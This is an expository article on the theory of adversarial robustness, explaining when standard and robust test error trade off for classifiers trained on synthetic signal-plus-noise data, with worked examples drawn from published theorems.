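# How standard and robust test error trade off in models trained on signal and noise

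## Standard error, robust error and data made of signal and noise

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of a digit to an image of handwriting. Training fits its parameters to labelled examples, and researchers usually judge it by how rarely it errs on new inputs of the same kind. A classifier can rarely err on such inputs and still misclassify almost every input that an adversary has altered slightly. Researchers in adversarial robustness study why this happens, and whether a classifier that withstands such alterations has to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Some have addressed both questions by proving theorems about artificial data, in which each input consists of a signal that depends on the label and random noise that does not.

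Even a simple model can have low standard error and high robust error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) used logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction did the most harm, it misclassified 99%, about twice as many as if it had always answered "3".

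### Two error rates

There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input x is a list of d numbers. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign. A perturbation is a vector δ that the adversary adds to x, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed for δ.

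Budgets in different norms are hard to compare directly. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every coordinate move by ε at once, so a perturbation in d dimensions can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. The small colour images in the CIFAR-10 dataset have 3,072 numbers each, so the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Differences in notation make comparison harder. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, writes an ℓ2 budget as ε√d, so ε = 0.08 in 100 dimensions means a length of 0.8.

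With a fresh pair (x, y) from the data distribution, the two errors are

standard test error = P( y·f(x) ≤ 0 )

robust test error = P( y·f(x + δ) ≤ 0 for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ).

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define them in essentially this way; other papers use the words natural, clean or risk for the same quantities. The robust error is never smaller than the standard error, because δ = 0 is always permitted, and the two are equal when ε = 0. When the classes are equally common, a classifier that gives every input the same label has standard and robust errors of 1/2, so a classifier with robust error near 1/2 does no better under perturbation than one that ignores its input. The definition keeps the label y fixed while x moves, so it assumes that a permitted perturbation does not change the correct label.

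Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust test error = standard test error + P( x is correctly classified and lies within ε of the decision boundary ).

The decision boundary is the set of points where f changes sign. If some permitted perturbation produces an error, then either x was already on the wrong side of the boundary, or it was on the correct side but close enough for the adversary to push it across. These cases are mutually exclusive, so the robust error is the sum of their probabilities. The first is the standard error, and Zhang and colleagues call the second the boundary error. It is the probability that an input lies on the correct side, in a strip of width ε next to the boundary. A classifier is accurate but fragile when few inputs are on the wrong side and many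 are in this strip.

### Gap, trade-off and the cost of a training method

Discussions of robustness often confuse three claims. A gap means that a classifier's robust error exceeds its standard error, and the difference is its boundary error. A trade-off means that no classifier in a given class, such as all linear classifiers or all functions, attains both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error in that class. An accuracy loss from training means that a procedure such as adversarial training may return a less accurate model than ordinary training would. The following sections treat these claims separately because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

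A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows that standard and robust error can trade off even when the rule with the lowest robust error has no gap between the two. The input is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the label switches every time the input advances by ε. The rule that follows the labels has a standard error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a switch. The constant rule has 50% for both, and no rule has a lower robust error. The example is harsh, though. A shift of size ε changes the correct label, so the rule that follows the labels is at fault only because the definition of robust error holds y fixed.

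Adversarial training can also raise standard error when no trade-off exists. With too few examples, or an optimiser that finds a poor solution, it may produce an inaccurate model even though another model would have both lower standard error and lower robust error.

Published benchmarks usually report little more than the gap between standard and robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones, a gap of about 18 points. It is also 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. That difference reflects both training and design, so Bunzel also matched each robust model to an ordinary one with the same or a closely related architecture. For CIFAR-10 under the same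 budget, the robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images than their matches, and 7.92 points less accurate where the match was exact. One robust model for the larger ImageNet dataset was 0.39 points more accurate than its baseline, though that baseline came from an older training recipe that later ones have improved on.

In Kumano's experiments on two-class tasks from the Tiny ImageNet dataset, adversarial training cut the gap between a six-layer transformer's standard and robust accuracy from 49.8 to 14.2 points, but it also lowered standard accuracy by 10.4 points, from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, the gap fell from 54.2 to 12.2 points and standard accuracy fell by 3.4 points. That smaller drop may be partly chance, since there were five runs with a spread of almost four points between them.

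None of these figures can establish a trade-off, because they describe only trained models, and a trade-off is a claim about every model in a class. Settling whether a trade-off exists requires knowing the data distribution, which is the main reason theorists define their own.

### Two ways of mixing signal and noise

The older of the two standard constructions is the Gaussian mixture. Toss a fair coin for the label y, then set

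x = yμ + ξ,

where μ is a fixed vector, the signal, and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. The inputs form two round clouds centred on +μ and −μ, which overlap more as σ grows. Schmidt and colleagues argue that this simplicity is a strength when the aim is to prove that something is hard, because any richer kind of data that can imitate the mixture inherits the difficulty.

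In a patch model, the signal and the noise occupy different parts of the input. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, build each input from two patches of d numbers. One patch is yμ and the other is Gaussian noise orthogonal to μ, and their order may vary from input to input. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, allow many noise patches alongside the single signal patch, and compare the signal to a cat's whisker and the noise to an uninformative background. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, give each class its own signal vector and let the adversary perturb every patch, with a separate budget τ for each.

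In the mixture, noise is added to the signal itself, so even the best possible rule sometimes errs. The patch model leaves the signal free of noise, so a perfect rule exists and any standard error comes from failing to learn it.

Both use the signal-to-noise ratio. A noise vector with variance σ² in each of d coordinates has a squared length of about σ²d, hence a length of about σ√d, and so

SNR = ‖μ‖₂ / (σ√d).

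The SNR differs from ‖μ‖₂/σ, which determines how much the two clouds overlap. If ‖μ‖₂ = 3σ and d = 10,000, the SNR is only 0.03, because the noise vector is about 33 times as long as the signal. But the noise spreads over all 10,000 directions, and its component along μ is only of order σ, so a classifier that knows μ errs on about one input in 740.

A low SNR is harmful when the classifier has to learn μ from examples. With n training examples, a natural estimate of μ is the average of yᵢxᵢ. If the classifier uses this average as its weight vector, the score of a training example contains ‖μ‖₂² from the signal and about σ²d/n from the example's own noise, which is part of the average. The ratio of the signal term to the noise term is n·SNR². When this ratio is small, the classifier fits its training examples mostly through their individual noise. This is the simplest form of noise memorisation,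 and it doesn't help on a fresh input because the noise there is new.

### Two-layer networks and adversarial training

Most of the theorems about neural networks concern networks with two layers,

f(x) = a₁φ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + a_mφ(⟨w_m, x⟩).

Each of the m neurons takes the inner product of the input with its weight vector w_r and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z). For patch data, a convolutional version applies every w_r to each patch separately and adds the outputs. Cao and colleagues fix the outer weights at +1/m and −1/m, train only the w_r, and raise the ReLU to a power q > 2.

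Training lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), averaged over the training examples. The loss is large when the score has the wrong sign and approaches zero as the score grows in the right direction. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them a short step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With signal and noise in separate patches, each step adds to w_r only some multiple of μ and some multiples of the noise vectors in the training set. At every moment, therefore,

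w_r = starting value + (a multiple of μ) + (multiples of ξ₁, …, ξ_n).

Cao and colleagues follow these coefficients through training. The neuron is learning the signal if the coefficient of μ grows, and memorising if the others grow. In their network, signal learning outpaces memorisation if n·SNR^q exceeds a threshold, up to logarithmic factors. This is the condition from the averaging example with a different power.

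Adversarial training changes the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ:

minimise over θ the expected value of ( the maximum of loss(θ; x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ).

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two: it searches for the perturbation of each training input that most increases the loss at the current weights, then takes a gradient step on the weights, treating the perturbed inputs as the data. Li and Li analyse a weighted form in which part of the loss comes from unperturbed inputs.

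The inner maximum has no formula when the model is a network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and brings it back if it leaves the permitted region. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. This is good evidence that the search comes near the worst case, though it could still miss an isolated perturbation with a higher loss. Robust error measured by attacking a network is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error.

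### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the inner problem has an exact solution. Call y⟨w, x⟩ the margin; the classifier is right when it is positive. A perturbation changes the margin to

y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩,

and the adversary wants the added term as negative as possible. The most that a vector of size ε can achieve is −ε‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is by definition the largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The worst perturbation thus lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖\*, and by the same amount for every input.

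If the budget is in the ℓ2 norm, the inner product is most negative when δ points opposite to yw, and the margin falls by ε‖w‖₂. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) uses this fact to reduce the adversary's search over a ball to a single number between −1 and 1. If the budget is in the ℓ∞ norm, as it was in the attack on the 3s and 7s, the adversary can shift each coordinate separately by ε against the sign of its weight, and the margin falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁.

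The ℓ∞ formula also explains why that attack is so damaging. Suppose all weights have the same magnitude. A perturbation with random signs moves the margin in proportion to √d, because most of the contributions cancel, while the adversary's perturbation moves it in proportion to d. For images of 784 pixels, the worst perturbation is therefore 28 times as damaging as a typical random one that moves every pixel equally far. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts this argument as the "linear explanation". Goodfellow and colleagues summed it up by observing that a simple linear model has adversarial examples once its input has enough dimensions.

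The same formula gives an accurate and robust rule for the two-patch model. The rule projects each patch onto μ and adds the results. The noise patch contributes nothing, so the margin is ‖μ‖₂² for every input. The full weight vector is two copies of μ and has length √2·‖μ‖₂, so an adversary with a total ℓ2 budget of ε can reduce the margin by at most ε√2·‖μ‖₂. Standard and robust error are therefore both zero when ε is below ‖μ‖₂/√2. Since this robust rule exists, a network trained on such data that fails under a smaller attack must have learned a different rule.

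### A gap without a trade-off

In the Gaussian mixture with an ℓ2 budget, both errors of a linear classifier follow from one calculation. The margin y⟨w, x⟩ has mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and the adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₂. Write θ for the angle between w and μ, and Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Then

standard test error = Φ( −‖μ‖₂ cos θ / σ )

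robust test error = Φ( −(‖μ‖₂ cos θ − ε) / σ ).

The length of w has dropped out and only its direction matters. Let the signal have length 3σ and let ε = σ.

| Angle between w and μ | Standard test error | Robust test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.1 |
| 45° | 1.7% | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| 60° | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24.2 |

Turning w away from μ raises both standard and robust error, so both are lowest when w points along μ. Even then, the adversary multiplies the error by about 17. Linear classifiers therefore have a gap between standard and robust error but no trade-off between them.

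*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves that a curved boundary cannot do better than a flat one. An input counts as a robust error when it lies within ε of the region where the classifier gives the wrong answer, so the adversary in effect thickens that region by ε. Among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability from being thickened. Replacing any classifier with one whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to μ therefore need not increase either error. The lowest robust error for budget ε equals the lowest standard error of the same problem with the signal multiplied by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂. Here the reduced signal is 2σ, which gives the robust error of 2.3%. No amount of data and no larger network can remove the 2.1-point gap between the two errors. Adversarial training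 with unlimited data would not reduce standard accuracy, since it would arrive at the same direction as ordinary training.

The two optima agree because the set-up is symmetric. Dobriban and colleagues show that the optima differ once one class is more common than the other, and Kumano shows that they can differ when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They also differ in an example by Tsipras and colleagues, where the most accurate classifier relies on many weakly predictive features that an ℓ∞ adversary can reverse.

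## When the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one

Even with unlimited data, the most accurate classifier may be far from the most robust one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is an independent Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. The average of all d has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so it predicts the label very well when d is large.

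When p = 0.95, η = 0.3 and d = 100, the average of the weak features has an expected value three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is wrong 0.13% of the time. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can subtract 0.6y from every weak feature, which moves the expected value to three standard deviations on the wrong side and makes the sign wrong 99.87% of the time. The sign of the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time with or without the attack, since a shift of 0.6 cannot change the sign of a number that is +1 or −1. The most accurate classifier combines the strong and weak features and errs about 0.05% of the time, but it depends heavily on the weak ones.

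The attack needs a smaller change to each weak feature as their number, d, grows. The average stays three standard deviations from zero if η is 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and a budget of 0.06 per feature is enough to reverse them all. The damage also depends on which norm limits the attack. In the example with 100 weak features, the ℓ∞ attack has an ℓ2 length of 6. An adversary limited to an ℓ2 length of 0.6 would raise the error of the average only to 0.8%.

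### Why the bound holds for every classifier

Tsipras and colleagues proved that when ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label.

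Attacked inputs with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 make up a fraction p/2 of all attacked inputs, and their weak features have mean −η. Ordinary inputs with y = −1 and x₁ = +1 have the same distribution but make up only (1 − p)/2 of all ordinary inputs. The classifier therefore answers +1 with the same probability a on both groups. This answer is right for the attacked inputs and wrong for the ordinary ones, so it adds ap/2 to the accuracy under attack and a(1 − p)/2 to the standard error, a ratio of p/(1 − p).

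When y = +1 and x₁ = −1, the fractions trade places and the ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is no larger because p is at least 1/2. The same reasoning covers y = −1. Adding up all four cases gives

accuracy under this attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any single permitted attack, so the bound follows. It holds regardless of the form of the classifier, the size of the network or the amount of training data.

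For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Classifiers with intermediate standard accuracy can also come close to the limit. For example, a rule that follows the strong feature on a random fifth of inputs and the average on the rest has 98.9% standard accuracy and about 19% robust accuracy, where the limit is 21%.

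Ordinary training finds the fragile rule here. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, fitted to the whole distribution with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Adversarial training gives it standard and robust accuracy of p. The trade-off is real, so more data or a better optimiser would not recover the lost standard accuracy.

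Linear classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, showed a similar pattern. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. An ordinary classifier restricted to well-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training, and giving it more pixels made it more accurate but less robust. These results don't show which features a deep network learns.

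### When Gaussian mixtures show a trade-off

The Gaussian mixture examined earlier had equally common classes, equal noise in every direction and perturbations bounded in ℓ2 norm. A trade-off can appear when any of these conditions fails.

Start with class imbalance. Let class +1 make up a fraction π of the inputs, and set σ = 1. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the most robust rule predicts +1 when

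⟨x, μ⟩/‖μ‖₂ > ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)).

Setting ε = 0 gives the most accurate rule. The attack in effect moves each class centre towards the other by ε. This weakens the evidence in the input, so the best rule relies more on one class being more common. In an example with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39, past the centre of the rare class at 1. The robust rule therefore misses 65% of unperturbed inputs from the rare class, up from 38%. Yet the most accurate rule has a robust error of 20.8%, worse than the 20% of a rule that always predicts the common class.

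Thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39 form the Pareto frontier, where neither error can be reduced without increasing the other. Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier of any form improves on this frontier.

With three classes arranged along a line, a trade-off can arise even when their sizes are similar. In one example, the outer classes each make up 35% of inputs and the middle class 30%. The most accurate rule reserves a band for the middle class, but a rule that never predicts the middle class is more robust. If the band is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every middle-class input out of it, and can also push inputs of the outer classes into it from either side.

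Unequal noise has a different effect, since it changes the direction of the best weight vector. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. Its eigenvalues are the noise variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The most accurate rule uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which divide each component of the signal by its noise variance. Against an ℓ2 budget of ε, the most robust rule uses

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

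Adding τ to every variance reduces the advantage of components with little noise. Suppose the signal has components 2 and 0.5, with noise variances 1 and 0.04. The most accurate classifier gives the smaller component about six times the weight of the larger one, because it has much less noise. At ε = 1, τ is about 0.79, and the most robust classifier gives the smaller component about half the weight of the larger one.

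Kumano states when the two weight vectors point in different directions in terms of r, the number of distinct noise variances among the directions in which the signal has a component. If r = 1, the noise variance is λ in all of those directions, and the weight vectors are μ/λ and μ/(λ + τ), which point the same way. If r is 2 or more and ε is positive, adding τ shrinks some components by a larger factor than others, so the weight vectors point in different directions. In the example above, r = 2.

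Kumano's theorem, from October 2026, concerns a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The model reads labelled examples of a new task together with an unlabelled query, and predicts the query's label without changing its weights. The tasks are Gaussian mixtures that differ only by a random rotation. If the model has at least r layers and is adversarially trained on unlimited tasks with unlimited examples in each, its standard error exceeds the lowest possible by a constant, which is zero if r = 1 or ε = 0 and positive otherwise. Under the same conditions, ordinary training leaves the model's robust error above the lowest possible by a constant.

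The number of layers matters because the robust weight vector is a combination of μ, Σμ and so on up to Σʳ⁻¹μ, and each layer lets the model form one more power of Σ. Having enough layers to form all these powers is sufficient, but the model may need fewer. In Kumano's simulations with r = 10, two layers came close to the optimum.

Few real datasets would have exactly equal noise in every direction that carries signal, so the condition r ≥ 2 is easy to meet. But the theorem guarantees only that the constant is positive. In the example with variances 1 and 0.04, the constant is 1.1 percentage points. If both signal components are 2 and the variances are 1 and 1.2, the constant is about 0.001 percentage points at the same budget.

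An ℓ∞ budget can create a trade-off even when the classes are balanced and the noise is the same in all directions. Dobriban and colleagues found that the most robust linear rule shrinks each component of μ toward zero by ε and drops any component smaller than ε in size. Its direction therefore differs from μ's unless all the non-zero components have the same size. In a Gaussian version of the example by Tsipras and colleagues, with unit variance, μ has one component of 2 and a hundred of 0.3, so at ε = 0.6 the robust rule uses only the large component.

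The formulas give the following errors for the three worked examples.

| Source of the trade-off | Most accurate rule: standard / robust error | Most robust rule: standard / robust error |
|---|---|---|
| One class makes up 20% of inputs | 11.2% / 20.8% | 13.7% / 18.6% |
| Noise variances of 1 and 0.04 | 0.07% / 77% | 1.2% / 13.0% |
| ℓ∞ budget, one large and 100 small components | 0.02% / 96% | 2.3% / 8.1% |

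Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, computed Pareto curves for linear classifiers against a different adversary, one that shifts the whole test distribution. The budget limits the root-mean-square distance that inputs move, so this adversary can move inputs near the boundary a long way and leave the rest unchanged. With balanced classes, uncorrelated noise of equal variance and ℓ2 distances, the curve again shrinks to a single point.

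With ℓ∞ distances and ten features, a trade-off appears and the curve lengthens as the budget grows. Correlation between features shifts the curve in a direction that depends on how the signal lines up with the noise. These curves may be incomplete because Mehrabi and colleagues find them by minimising weighted sums of the two errors, which is guaranteed to recover the whole frontier only if both errors are convex functions of the classifier's weights. They assume that misclassification error is convex, but it isn't. Their single-point result does not rely on this assumption.

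### Regression and the signal-to-noise threshold

For a linear classifier with no threshold, only the direction of the weight vector matters. In regression, where the model predicts a number, the vector's length matters too, and this creates a trade-off even with uncorrelated inputs and an ℓ2 budget. Let y = ⟨θ\*, x⟩ plus noise of standard deviation σ, where the components of x are uncorrelated and have unit variance. An attack of length ε can change the prediction ⟨θ, x⟩ by up to ε‖θ‖₂. Shrinking θ makes the prediction less sensitive to the attack but also less accurate.

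Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derives a threshold for this conflict. If ε is much larger than σ/‖θ\*‖₂ and ‖θ\*‖₂²/σ² is not small, no linear predictor can keep both its standard and its robust squared error within a constant factor of σ², the lowest possible standard error. Bahmani calls ‖θ\*‖₂²/σ² the signal-to-noise ratio, but it differs from the SNR defined earlier because it compares the predictable variation in y with the noise in y.

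Suppose σ = 1 and ‖θ\*‖₂ = 10, which puts the threshold at about 0.1, and let ε = 0.5. Against Mehrabi and colleagues' adversary, a linear predictor has robust squared error (√(standard error) + ε‖θ‖₂)². The true coefficients have a standard error of 1 and a robust error of 36. The most robust linear predictor shrinks the coefficients by about 6%, which raises the standard error to 1.33 and lowers the robust error only to 34.4.

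Less noise in the relation between x and y lowers the threshold, because the best standard error falls while the damage from the attack stays the same. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the threshold also scales as 1/√d, like the budget that reverses the weak features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues.

Bahmani proves the threshold for regression, so the threshold does not directly determine when a Gaussian mixture has a trade-off. For classification, Bahmani shows that the standard and robust errors add up to at least the probability that an input lies within ε of a decision boundary. This bound adds little because the decomposition by Zhang and colleagues already implies that the robust error alone is at least that probability.

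### Separated classes in real images

In all the classification examples above, the classes overlap, so even the best rule sometimes errs. However, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images of different classes lie further apart than the usual perturbation budgets, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist.

If any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can assign each point to the class of its nearest input. A perturbed input lies within ε of its own class and more than ε from the other, so this classifier is always right. There is therefore no trade-off on such data, and any accuracy lost in adversarial training must be due to the training procedure or limits on the model.

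However, the distances between images in a dataset are weak evidence that the underlying classes are separated, because in high dimensions samples lie far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap. In the example with 100 weak features and a budget of 0.6, the probability that two inputs with opposite labels lie within 1.2 of each other in the ℓ∞ norm is below 10⁻²⁴. A dataset of a million such inputs would almost certainly look well separated, yet no classifier with 99% standard accuracy on this distribution has more than 19% robust accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues note that Gaussian mixtures are never separated in the required sense, and that truncating them to enforce separation would lead to a large test error.

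Human vision is better evidence for the objection, since people usually recognise an image despite such small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even where a perfect classifier exists, a model may rely on fragile features and lose accuracy when robust training stops it from using them. But that loss would result from how the model is trained, not from a trade-off between standard and robust error.

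### How far a robust boundary moves

If the classes overlap, the most robust classifier may still be close to the most accurate one when the budget is small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound the distance between the two for classifiers of unrestricted complexity. They compare the regions that the two classifiers assign to the same class and measure how far a point in one region can be from the other, within a bounded part of the input space.

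With unlimited data, this distance is at most of order ε if the most accurate classifier has a smooth boundary, and at most of order √ε if its boundary has corners. These bounds require the two classes to have continuous densities whose difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

A rough calculation explains both rates. The robust error counts inputs in a strip around the boundary as errors, so it is higher when the boundary is long or runs through crowded regions. Moving a curved piece slightly inwards shortens it and reduces the strip's contribution to the error by an amount proportional to ε times the curvature. If the piece is already a distance t from the most accurate boundary, moving it further increases the standard error in proportion to t. On a smooth boundary the curvature is bounded, so the two effects balance when t is of order ε. Rounding off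 a corner over a distance t gives a curvature of about 1/t, so they balance when t ≈ ε/t, or t ≈ √ε.

In the imbalanced mixture, standard error rises smoothly as the threshold moves. When ε = 0.1, the threshold moves by 0.08 and standard error rises by 0.04 percentage points. When ε = 0.5, the threshold moves by 0.69 and the error rises by 2.5 points. The rise is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, because inputs nearest the original threshold are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

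Two classifiers can have boundaries that are close together and still differ greatly in accuracy. In the example with 100 weak features, a shift of 0.6 in each feature moves their average by six standard deviations, so two classifiers whose boundaries are 0.6 apart in the ℓ∞ norm can label almost every input differently. The constants in the bound depend on the distribution, and for smooth boundaries the constant grows in proportion to the dimension if other properties stay fixed.

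The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, however flexible, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers when they contrast their own result with earlier work on low-complexity classifiers. The two results are compatible because the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem has no continuous density, since its strong feature takes only two values, and because the perturbation budget there equals the full distance between the class means of each weak feature.

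### Perturbations that change the evidence

The attack in the proof shifts the weak features to where they would be under the opposite label. Someone who knew the distribution and saw only the attacked input would usually predict that label. Robust error still counts this prediction as a mistake.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) proposes a measure that excludes such cases. It is based on what the paper calls consistent attacks, which change the model's answer without changing the score that determines each label's probability for a given input.

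If the true score is ⟨w\*, x⟩, a consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to w\*. It can therefore reduce the margin of a linear classifier with weight vector w only through the component of w perpendicular to w\*. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the reduction is at most ε‖w‖₂ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and w\*. An attack that need not be consistent can reduce the margin by ε‖w‖₂, so the consistency requirement in effect shrinks the budget to ε sin θ. A classifier aligned exactly with w\* is immune to consistent perturbations, but limited training data usually leaves some angle between w and w\*.

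In the balanced Gaussian mixture with equal noise in all directions, the score is proportional to ⟨μ, x⟩, so the same formula applies. For a signal of length 3σ and ε = σ, it gives these errors:

| Angle between w and μ | Standard error | Robust error, consistent attacks only | Robust error, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.13% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 45° | 1.7% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| 60° | 6.7% | 26.3% | 30.9% |

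If only consistent perturbations count, the gap between the best classifier's standard and robust error disappears, because only perturbations that move inputs towards the other class can cause it to misclassify them. A similar argument applies to any distribution. The most accurate classifier predicts the more probable label, which depends only on the score, so a consistent perturbation cannot change its prediction. Its robust error therefore equals its standard error, and no classifier can have a lower value of either, so all the classification trade-offs in this section would disappear.

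This criterion is strict because a perturbation can change the score slightly without changing the correct label. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat their measure as a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error as an upper bound.

For images, the answer also depends on what makes a label correct. A faint pattern of pixels may predict the label well across a dataset. An attack that reverses this pattern changes the statistical evidence for the label, but a person still sees the same object. If human judgement defines the label, the correct answer has not changed, and a model that changes its prediction is wrong. The usual robust error is then the appropriate measure, and using such patterns can make a model more accurate but less robust.

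## What limited training data adds to the trade-off

The trade-offs in the previous section remain no matter how much data a learner has. Others arise only because the training set is finite. In those cases, one classifier has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error, but the training examples are not enough to identify it, and the training method produces a different one.

### Why robustness takes more examples

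Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples from the Gaussian mixture a learner needs to reach a low standard error and a low robust error. They gave the signal μ a length of √d, so its components have a typical size of 1, and set σ to a small constant times d^(1/4). A single example is then enough for a standard error of at most 1% if the learner uses yx as its weight vector. The learner can reach an equally low robust error under an ℓ∞ budget of ε by averaging yᵢxᵢ over a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

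The averaging has to remove noise from the weights. Suppose every component of μ is 1. After n examples, each weight is 1 plus leftover noise with standard deviation σ/√n. This noise largely cancels out of the margin on a fresh input, but it increases ‖w‖₁, which makes an ℓ∞ attack more damaging. Per coordinate, the signal adds 1 to the margin, while the adversary removes about 0.8εσ/√n as long as noise dominates the weights. The classifier therefore withstands the attack only once n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². Because σ² is proportional to √d, this threshold also grows in proportion to √d for a fixed ε.

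For d = 1,000,000, σ² = 250 and ε = 0.25, this threshold is ten examples. With one example, the standard error is about 0.003% and the robust error is practically 100%. With ten, the robust error is still about 58%, and with twenty it is below 0.001%. More data lowers both errors, so they don't conflict here, but the robust error starts to fall much later.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning algorithm can do much better. In their proof, they draw each component of μ from a standard normal distribution. The learner's best estimate of μ is then the training average shrunk toward zero, and with few examples every component of that estimate is smaller than ε. The adversary can therefore subtract the estimate from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training data, so any classifier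 errs on about half of the attacked inputs.

This argument holds while n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. The logarithm weakens the bound. For example, with d = 100 million, ε = 0.25 and σ again equal to half of d^(1/4), averaging needs about 100 examples, but the proof rules out success only for training sets of up to about four examples.

Robustness does not always require the extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second kind of data, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough to make both standard and robust error low. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced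 the number of training images it needed to be robust. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference.

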